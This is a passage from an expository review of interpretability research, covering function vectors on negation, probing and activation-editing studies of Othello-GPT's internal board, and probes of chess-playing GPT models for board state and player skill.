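An abstract function should also apply to inputs that differ from the examples. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested this with GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on real review sentences containing word combinations that did not occur in the examples. One task was to find the negating word, and the other was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often".

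The researchers counted only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples in the prompt. On these sentences, the vectors reached an accuracy of about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 for finding the negating word. For finding its scope, they reached between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the form of the answer.

The success on negating words is weak evidence of generalisation. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-J found the right word in 62.0% of all sentences and Qwen3 in 64.3%, while always answering "not" would score 64.7%. A vector that only made "not" more likely could therefore do well on this task, so the vector may store output words here.

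The scope task is more revealing in Qwen3. With examples, the model copied the right words in 76.0% of sentences, compared with 55.7% for a rule that copies everything from the negating word onwards. The model evidently picked up something beyond that rule, but the vectors transferred this ability poorly. The length of the answers may be the reason, since one vector often fails to sustain a task over several output tokens. However, the vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope. That version is hard for the models even with examples. Qwen3 scored 32.6%, well below the 56.9% it would get by always giving the last word of the sentence.

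Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this is because a task vector replaces the existing state, including the results of earlier computation, while a function vector only adds to it. If so, some of the failures come from how researchers insert the vector, and the vector may contain more information than these scores indicate.

### Selecting a function and representing it

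Opiełka and colleagues define an abstract representation as one that encodes the relation and discards surface details such as language and question type. Function vectors meet only part of this definition. They work for many different words and survive changes of template, but they also encode the format. The researchers therefore propose writing such a vector as a(f, φ), where f is the function and φ is the format. Concept vectors come closer to the definition, but they cannot trigger a task, which is the ability that made function vectors interesting.

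"Representation of a function" is also too strong if it suggests that the vector contains the procedure for computing the answer. The same country-to-capital vector is used for every country, so the knowledge that links France to Paris must be in the weights. In Nadaf's models, steering worked best on tasks where the model already did relatively well without examples or steering, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. A function vector is therefore closer to a command that selects an operation, in a form suited to a particular kind of prompt.

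It is unclear whether the model uses its more abstract representation when it selects that operation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect the relation and function-vector heads then apply it. But the two kinds of head lie in similar layers, and patching individual concept heads had little effect, so the researchers consider it equally possible that the concept heads form a separate backup circuit.

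## The board inside Othello-GPT

A context vector encodes which task a prompt demonstrates, but a representation of a world has to encode many facts at once and be updated as the text continues. The correct state at each word of ordinary prose is hard to define, whereas a short program can compute the state of a board game after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues therefore trained a network only on lists of Othello moves and looked for the state of the board in its activations.

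### The game and the network

Othello players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

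The flips make the board hard to track. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, because no disc leaves the board. But a disc's colour can change many times, and one move can flip discs several squares away.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its hidden state has 512 entries. Its vocabulary contains 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. The input doesn't indicate who made a move, which discs flipped, or even that there is a board. The token vectors start out random, so they don't initially encode that C4 is next to B4.

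Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. They had about 140,000 championship games and held back a fifth of them for validation. The random games contain no strategy, so a model trained on them only has to learn which moves are legal.

In games it had not seen, the model trained on random games gave an illegal move as its most probable next move in 0.01% of cases. The rate was 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

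To test whether the model had simply memorised games, *Emergent World Representations* left part of the game tree out of the training data. Black has four possible first moves, and the new training set of 20 million games excluded every game that opened with one of them, C5. A model trained on this set still made illegal predictions in only 0.02% of cases, so memorised sequences can't explain its accuracy. Some test positions may still have been familiar, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

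*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) retested the released model on 1,000 new random games and found that 99.94% of its predictions were legal, falling to 98.67% after a pass. The input doesn't mark passes, so the model has to infer from the moves alone that the same player moves twice in a row.

### Probing each square

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the hidden state at the latest move. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer.

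| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes extracted little information about the board. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, which averages about 47% over a game. A probe that identifies every empty square but guesses the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the other 53%, an error of about 27%. The linear probe's error on the network with random weights was almost exactly the same, and training the network lowered it by only six points.

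The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one on the network with random weights, so it couldn't work out the flips from the traces of the moves that network preserved. On the model trained on random games, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

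Moderately sized probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. This suggests that the network takes a little time to register a change and later loses some of the information.

### Changing one disc

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations so that the probe classified one disc differently, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. For example, a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with F4, the white disc on E4 is trapped between F4 and D4 and turns black. White now has only D5 and can legally play D3, F3 or F5. If we turn only E4 back to white, White's legal moves become C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4. A network that relies on an internal board should therefore stop predicting F3 and start predicting C4, E6 and G4.

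The edit works as follows.

1. The model processes the moves played so far. The researcher takes the hidden state x at the last move, after layer 4, and the probe decodes the board B from it.
2. The researcher chooses a board B′ that differs from B in one square and computes a loss 𝓛, which is low when the probe gives B′ a high probability. Gradient descent normally adjusts a network's weights. Here all the weights stay fixed and the researcher adjusts the hidden state instead, in steps of size α: x ← x − α ∂𝓛/∂x.
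3. The next layer processes the edited state. It can still draw on the unedited states at earlier moves and may partly restore the original disc, so the researcher repeats the edit after this layer and every later one.
4. If B′ allows N legal moves, the researcher compares them with the model's N most probable moves.

The error is the number of legal moves missing from the model's list plus the number of illegal moves on it. The model's list and the list of legal moves both have N entries, so each illegal move displaces a legal one and adds two to the error.

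Li and colleagues tested the edit on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. Without the edit, the model's predictions for B had an average error of 2.68 against the legal moves of the reachable boards and 2.59 against those of the unreachable ones. The edit reduced these errors to 0.12 and 0.06. An average error of 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred positions.

The unreachable boards are the harder test because no sequence of moves leads to them. The board with E4 turned back to white is one example, because Black's first move always flips exactly one disc and so never leaves White with two. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no matching sequence to predict from. To find the legal moves, the network has to apply something like the rules to the edited board. The error was lower on the unreachable boards than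 on the reachable ones, but the two sets contain different positions, so the difference may not mean much.

The effect of the edits depends on the layer where they start. Edits that start before layer 4 alter states that do not yet represent the board reliably. If the edits start near the end, they change the probe's output, but too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves.

Li and colleagues also used the edit to find out which discs a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred move fell. In the model trained on random games, almost all the important squares were ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in one line, only the disc next to the new one mattered. This follows from the rules, since if a disc further along changes colour, the move still traps the discs before it. When a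 move trapped discs along more than one line, breaking one line did not remove the prediction, and the move is indeed still legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, as one would expect if it had learned from experts who choose moves strategically.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The nonlinear probe's success did not show how the network stores the board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered the edits strong evidence that the network uses what the probe found. But a flexible probe can do part of the computation itself, and he suspected that the underlying features were simpler.

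The clue came from neurons that behaved differently on odd and even moves. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 black on odd moves, and when D1 was black and E2 white on even moves. Because the players alternate turns, the discs' colours swap between the two cases, but each disc's owner stays the same relative to the player about to move. The network evidently encodes whether a disc belongs to that player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

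A linear probe for black and white misses this because a disc's absolute colour is the product of two variables. Let r = 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and r = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t = 1 if it is Black's turn and t = −1 if it is White's. If c = 1 for a black disc and c = −1 for a white one, then c = r · t.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | r | t | c = r · t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
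| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

The four cases follow the same pattern as the earlier example of a nonlinear property, and no linear probe can separate black from white. Suppose a probe computes a score s = ar + bt + d and classifies the disc as black when s is positive and white when it is negative. The two black cases give a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding them gives d > 0. The two white cases give a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, and adding them gives d < 0. No choice of a, b and d therefore satisfies all four inequalities.

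A nonlinear probe can combine r and t as in the earlier example. Nanda suspects that the original probe did something like this, in which case the network would have computed everything except the last step, which the probe added. When he trained a linear probe on odd moves only, t was constant and the probe was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked reasonably well on even moves once he reversed its answers.

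Despite this calculation, a network could represent absolute colour linearly by computing the product and storing it. This would be of little use in Othello-GPT, because the rules are the same for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other side, the legal moves stay the same. With relative colours, one set of weights can therefore find the legal moves for either player.

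Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, measured the difference on 1,000 games. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer and 99.6% at the best one, or about one wrong square in every four boards. Linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%, while nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. For comparison, always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

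This was a real test of the linear representation hypothesis because the answer was in doubt. Nanda reports that fellow interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

Nanda and colleagues think their finding adds to the original result rather than contradicting it. The network does represent absolute colour nonlinearly, and the original researchers had probed for the categories that people see on the board. Whether a representation is linear also depends on which feature one looks for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. That activation is nonlinear in the distance but linear in the squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

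### Editing with a single direction

If relative colour is linear, changing a disc shouldn't require gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector to the hidden state at the last move:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength. The same direction works for both players, but a fixed "black" vector could not, because turning a white disc black means raising r from −1 to 1 on Black's turn and lowering it from 1 to −1 on White's.

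They used the error measure of Li and colleagues on 1,000 test cases, and added a new test in which they erased a disc.

| Edit | Error without an edit | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing a disc always creates an impossible position, because the board must have t + 4 discs after t moves. The network still predicts the moves that would be legal without the disc.

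Vector addition, the simpler method, also gives better evidence about what the network represents. Gradient descent can change all 512 entries of the hidden state to satisfy the probe, so it might produce a strange state that happens to give the right output. With vector addition, the direction is fixed and the experimenter chooses only how far to move the state along it.

Editing a single layer isn't always enough, however. Nanda and colleagues added the vector at every layer and found that the predictions change only if the edit covers enough layers. They suggest that the later layers still use information written before the edit, or that the network partly repairs its computation afterwards. In his first experiments, Nanda reversed a disc's coordinate after layer 4 only. This worked on individual positions but needed some tuning, and he called these experiments the weakest part of his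 investigation.

The 64 linear probes also treat the squares as unrelated, although "mine" presumably means the same thing on F5 as on F6. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes leave out. Li and colleagues had found a hint of this structure when they reduced the probes' weights to three dimensions and joined the points of neighbouring squares, which gave a shape somewhat like the board. The same plot for a network with random weights was a more jumbled grid, so part of the pattern may come from the moves themselves.

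### How much the moves give away

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how much of the board can be decoded from a simple summary of the moves. For each square, Garg gave a set of decoders, including nonlinear ones, the player who had placed a disc there and the number of moves since then. The decoders also received a few details such as the move number, but nothing about flips, so their input described the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

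| Squares classified as | From disc placement, without flips | Linear probe on Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74% |
| "Mine", "theirs" or empty | 81% | 99% |

The linear probe for absolute colour therefore gives no evidence that the network tracks flips, but the linear probe for relative colour does, because it recovers 92% of what the placements leave unexplained. The comparison is fairly strict because the decoders could be nonlinear, whereas the probe was linear. Garg acknowledges that a summary that approximated the flips with simple rules would score higher than 81%, but it would have to get close to 99% to explain the probe's accuracy.

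The result is also relevant to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned world model, which excludes anything an equally simple function can recover from the raw input. This rules out whether a square is empty, which can be read directly from the list of moves, but the network has to compute the colours of the discs.

### Smaller models

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained new models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. Linear probes on their full-sized model confirmed the relative encoding. Probe accuracy for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last layers, while accuracy for black and white stayed at about 75%. Even the smallest model, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

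A test of whether the models use the board starts with a partial game and two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. The model is run on the game with the second move added, and its hidden state at one layer is changed so that the linear probe decodes the board after the first move. If the model relies on the decoded board, its scores for all possible following moves should resemble those it gives after the first move. The resemblance is measured by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

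In the 8-layer model, the edit worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although probes are close to their most accurate there. A model with four layers and one head gave similar results. In the one-layer models, linear probes could decode the board about as well as in the first layer of the large model, but editing it didn't change the predictions to match. The one-layer models therefore contain board information that a probe can read but that the model doesn't use in the form the probe finds.

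The architecture may largely account for this. After the researcher edits the output of the only layer, the model does little more than compute a weighted sum for each move. Legality depends on combinations of squares, such as an opposing disc next to the new one and a friendly disc behind it, which a weighted sum can't evaluate. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why late edits fail in the large model. The negative result shows that the decoded board is not an intermediate step towards the one-layer model's predictions, but not whether a model with more layers after that point would use it.

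The board in the one-layer models is also incomplete. At about 91% accuracy, roughly six squares per position are wrong. Garg's decoders, which ignored flips, reached 81%, so the single layer seems to gain only about half of the accuracy that tracking every flip would add.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on surface statistics late in the game because few continuations remain. However, Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30 and reduced the error from 1.99 to 0.11. Their method changed every layer rather than one, and they judged it by whether the predicted moves were legal. The model's internal board therefore still influences its predictions late in the game, at least when the edit is this broad. They also found signs that the network has other ways of finding legal moves at that stage.

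### Seven other architectures

The models discussed so far all closely resemble GPT-2. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest have about 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not it had been pretrained on ordinary text. With smaller training sets, pretraining often made the results worse.

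When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the difficulty of planning ahead. But a legal move requires no strategy, and a model that tracks the board after its own move should find the second move about as easy as the first. The increase is a reason for some caution about how well these models track the board, although it may also come from how the test elicited two moves.

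Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. They looked for a linear map W from one model's final-layer states to another's, without specifying which states belonged to the same position. They trained a second network to detect which model a state came from, and trained W to make this impossible. They then refined W using the pairs of states that matched best. The reported accuracy is the average cosine similarity between the mapped states of one model and the states of the other.

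This measures how closely two models agree. The calculation doesn't use the true board, so a high score can't show that either model represents it. Final-layer states are also close to the prediction, so two models that predict the same next moves may have similar states there even if neither represents the board.

The scores for individual pairs of models, trained on only 20,000 games, ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. At that stage, the models still chose illegal moves in 27 to 38% of positions from the random games. High agreement between models that make illegal moves so often suggests that the score captures something much simpler than an accurate representation of the board.

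In Yuan and Søgaard's examples, the square whose vector was most similar to that of the predicted move was next to it on the real board. This suggests that the models learn which squares are adjacent, but it does not show whether they track the colours of the discs. Their study shows that many architectures can learn to play legally from moves alone, but the evidence that a model tracks the discs and uses that information still comes from probes and edits on the GPT-2-style models.

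## How Othello-GPT computes the board: one model or many heuristics

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board in its hidden state and that its predictions depend on this representation. They don't show how the network computes the board from a list of moves. A person would start from the four central discs and apply the same flipping rule after every move. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network instead combines many small rules, each tied to particular squares and each sometimes wrong. If so, the network may represent the board well without having learned the game's rule for updating it.

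### Finding the empty squares

To find the empty squares, the network only has to register which tokens have appeared. Nanda and colleagues traced this step to the attention heads in the first layer. If e(m) is the vector of the token for square m, and V and O are the two weight matrices through which a head passes what it reads, the head writes

p(m) = e(m) V O

to later positions. Nanda and colleagues compared p(m) with the probe's direction for "m is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, so the heads write almost the opposite of "empty". After this step, a linear probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Before it, when the hidden state contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, the figure is 76.8%.

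*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note that Lin and colleagues link to, reports that one first-layer head carries the move from one turn back, another carries the move from two turns back, and others attend to all the earlier moves of one player. The latest move needs no attention head, because its token is already at the current position. For each playable square, the first MLP has a neuron that activates when the latest move is on that square.

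### Why the network can't replay the game

Working out who owns each disc is harder, because it depends on every flip so far. Suppose the network computed the board after move t from the finished board after move t − 1, and let ℓ(t) be the layer in which board t is finished. Attention in any layer can read only what earlier layers have written at previous positions, so

ℓ(t) ≥ ℓ(t − 1) + 1

If the network computed each board from the finished board before it, each move would need at least one more layer than the last. A network with eight layers would run out after about eight moves, and a game can last 60. The network therefore has to work on the boards for all positions at once, using unfinished versions of the earlier ones.

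Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in Othello-GPT that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. Together, these heads provide the owner of every disc that has never flipped. A linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97%. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of flips detected.) To test whether the network uses this information, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the hidden state. The average error in predicting the altered board's legal moves fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This shows that the flip information influences the predictions, though editing the disc's owner directly works better.

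Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, attention in the second layer restored the owner of D3 from a flip three moves earlier, and the MLP then recorded that the latest move had flipped the disc again. To test this more widely, Maar kept only the hidden state's average and the parts that encode ownership and flips, then computed the attention heads' output from these alone. The resulting colours matched those in the real attention output for 81.8% of discs. Maar calls the account a rough approximation, which seems fair, since flips alone gave 76.8%.

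### Legal moves before the finished board

If the network computed the whole board before deriving the legal moves from it, the board should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer in which the probes classify all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's last step to each layer's output and found the first layer in which the top N predictions are exactly the N legal moves.

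From about move 30, the legal moves are often correct at an earlier layer than the board is, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game. Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, so Nanda and colleagues also tried requiring 90% of the squares, or only the discs that make each legal move legal. The moves still often came first. The comparison if anything favours the board, because the probes that read the board were trained for each layer, while the network's last step, which produces the moves, was trained only for the final one.

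Yet the board still matters at this stage, since editing the network's representation of it after move 30 changes the predictions to match. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves. One uses the board, and simpler ones may be good enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be legal. For example, a circuit might combine "empty" with whether the player's own discs surround the square. Another explanation they consider is that early layers make a rough guess and later layers refine it using the board.

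The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Perhaps the network doesn't need a perfect board once it has shortcuts, or perhaps it learned the shortcuts because it can't compute the board reliably. Nanda and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

### One rule and its mistakes

The most detailed evidence for local rules comes from a single neuron in the second layer. It implements roughly this rule: if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The four squares lie in a line, so a disc placed on A4 often traps discs along it, which are then "yours" from the next player's point of view. The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied because the game starts with a disc there.

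*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another of the project's working notes, traces the mechanism.

1. When the latest move is A4, the neuron that detects this move activates in the first layer. This pushes the rule neuron to activate in the second.
2. Three first-layer heads carry information about whether B4 appeared earlier in the list of moves. If it didn't, another first-layer neuron activates and holds the rule neuron back.
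3. If nothing holds it back, the rule neuron adds "yours" to the representation of all three squares.

The note examines the rule in 50 games. In 13 of them, the player who played A4 did not own both B4 and C4 afterward. In six of these, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the two squares still belonged to the opponent, because A4 had trapped discs along a different line. The neuron activated anyway and pushed the representation the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake in all seven games, by layer 4 at the latest (layers are numbered 0 to 7).

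Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network assembles the whole board from many such rules. In their plots, the probes' readings for a square often swing towards one owner and back over the first few layers, as expected if many fallible rules each contribute a little. But the rule for A4 accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change in C4's reading between two layers, at one move of one game. One well-understood rule is a small sample, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also have learned a single compact algorithm.

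### Neurons that detect legal moves

The evidence is broader for the second half of the computation, from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each with an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. They found 610 neurons that each detect patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. By this standard, neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rises to 90.6% if the threshold is lowered to 0.9 and neurons that serve several moves are included.

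Removing these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move in question by 1.5 percentage points on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03. Removing them in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer lowers the probabilities of moves so that all legal moves end up about equally likely, as they were in the training data.

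Maar also looked for neurons that follow similarly simple rules for flips. Each proposed rule specified a disc at the end of the line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. For each move, Maar kept the neurons that matched the applicable rules and replaced the rest with their average activation. The remaining neurons reproduced the flips no better than a network with every neuron replaced, except in later layers, where many neurons matched and so were kept. Maar considers this mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules, but says the code may have had a bug. The result is stronger evidence against one neuron per rule than against a bag of overlapping heuristics. If each rule contributes only part of a change, as the one for A4 does, a few neurons shouldn't be enough to reproduce it.

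### Extracting the rules automatically

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to search every neuron for rules. A decision tree predicts a value, in this case the neuron's activation, from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a square was "mine", "yours" or empty, whether it was the latest move, and whether its disc had just flipped. They fitted the trees to 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row.

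Each path through a tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine" (Singh and colleagues number the rows and columns differently). A neuron with several such paths activates when any of its rules is true. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for about 45% of neurons (913 of 2,048). They did better than a sparse linear model, which suggests that these neurons respond to combinations of squares rather than just adding up evidence from each square.

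Singh and colleagues then replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They removed the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern, then measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal and in control positions where only the other pattern did.

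| Effect on the move | All 60 squares, matching pattern | All 60 squares, control | Outer 48 squares, matching pattern | Outer 48 squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

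The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns in their rules. Singh and colleagues summarise the difference as roughly five- to tenfold, but this fits only the two strictest measures on the outer squares. The average fall in probability is about twice as large as in the control. Even on the outer squares, the move keeps at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so other components must also support it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

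Some of these may be rules that the trees are too shallow to express. For example, a move that traps three discs depends on five squares, but a path can check only four. Others, such as the attention heads that copy colours from earlier moves, may not be local rules.

### Does a board built from local rules count as a world model?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what a simple function can recover from the network's activations, regardless of how the network computed it. By that definition, Othello-GPT could have a world model even if it computes the board with many heuristics. They compare its hidden state to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build the board while several layers also use it. Nanda similarly describes many early circuits computing one board and many later circuits each using it.

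Singh and colleagues offer some support for a single board. They removed the probe's directions for each square from the hidden state after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states, so that layer contains no second linear copy of the board. The local rules write to a common board, which the network then uses for its predictions. This makes the network very different from a collection of rules that map past moves directly to predicted moves.

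A comment on Lin and colleagues' post questions the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. An ordinary program that finds legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine did all the checks at once, someone without the source code might take them for unrelated rules. On this view, what matters is whether a short description generates all the checks.

A finite list of patterns covers every legal move in Othello. Each pattern specifies a square to play on, one of eight directions, and a number of opposing discs in that direction that leaves room for one of the player's own discs beyond them. An 8-by-8 board has 168 such patterns for each of the four straight directions and 91 for each of the four diagonal ones, which gives 4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036, exactly Lin and colleagues' total. This total includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, which are never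 empty. Neurons that together detect most of these patterns come close to a parallel version of the real rule, although the network has to store each case separately.

The case against a single model is stronger for the flips. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which credits the network with a model of the game, describes Othello as a deterministic process that updates the board and a test of legality. The update is a single rule that holds for every line on the board. The neuron for A4 does not handle the same pattern elsewhere, and its rule is false in some ordinary positions. That rule is a guess that is usually right, not a rule of Othello, so a short description of the game would not generate it. The network relies on later layers to correct the guess when it is wrong.

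Such a system may get worse as the errors become harder to correct. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This measure is stricter than checking whether the top prediction is legal. The result doesn't prove that local rules cause the endgame decline, but a program that applied the real rule would not decline.

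The network's representation of the board is also biased towards squares that matter for the next prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes are less accurate on squares that don't affect the next legal moves, and that the gap widens in deeper layers. When they traced the training signal, the part from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero for these squares. The network still learned to represent them, for two reasons. Attention can carry the information to later positions, where it helps predict later moves. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that is useful for a square at one point in the game also runs when that square doesn't matter.

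Othello-GPT represents even squares that are irrelevant to the next move. This supports the idea of a general board, because a pure predictor of the next move would not need to represent them. But Othello-GPT represents the discs on those squares less accurately, and a complete model of the game would not lose accuracy just because a disc is irrelevant to the next move.

The evidence on heuristics suggests that Othello-GPT can use statistical regularities to build an internal board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats superficial statistics and an internal board as alternatives, and concludes that the network maintains a board. The network has a world representation in the sense used here, and uses it. It also has something close to the rule for legal moves, stored case by case. It seems to lack the rule for flipping discs, but approximates it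 well enough to get nearly every square right. How much this matters depends on whether the approximation gives the same result for different move sequences that reach the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this and found that the network trained on random games does well and the one trained on championship games does poorly.

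## Chess, grid walks and hidden processes: what decides the form of a representation

Othello-GPT represents a disc less accurately when it doesn't affect the next legal moves. This suggests that the prediction task determines which facts about a world a network represents. The network has to distinguish two situations only if they lead to different continuations. But "continuation" could mean just the next token or all the tokens that follow, and two situations can agree on the next token and differ later. The idea also leaves open the shape of the representation. Researchers have examined both questions on chess games, on artificial sequences for which they can calculate the best possible predictor, and on a commercial model that has to predict where a line of text ends.

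### The board and the players in recorded chess games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two GPT models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models received the games in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted one character at a time. They made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300 Elo, they scored 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Memorised games can't explain these results, because by the tenth turn none of the 100 games Karvonen sampled still matched a game in the training data.

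Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. They were 99.6% accurate on the larger model, compared with about 75% on a network with random weights. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves so that the probes could use the same "mine" and "yours" encoding as in Othello-GPT.

Karvonen tested whether the models use this board by editing their hidden states. He found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the hidden state, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Without the edit, about 41% of the models' moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because they still tried to move it. With the edit, the figure rose to 92.0% for the larger model.

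The edited model used the altered board to some extent, rather than only avoiding moves of the deleted piece. Just 85.4% of its moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. One such move could be a queen moving to the vacated square. In one example, though, the edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings.

Human games also differ from random games in that some players are more skilled than others. Suppose that strong players find a certain winning move 80% of the time and weak players 20%. If both are equally common, a model that can't distinguish them does best by giving the move a probability of 50%. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that the player is strong, the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Estimating skill therefore improves prediction, even though the game record given to the model doesn't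 include it.

Karvonen trained probes to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. They were 90.5% accurate on the larger model and 69.3% on a network with random weights. Probes that predicted the exact rating had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network. This advantage is smaller, partly because most of the players had similar ratings.

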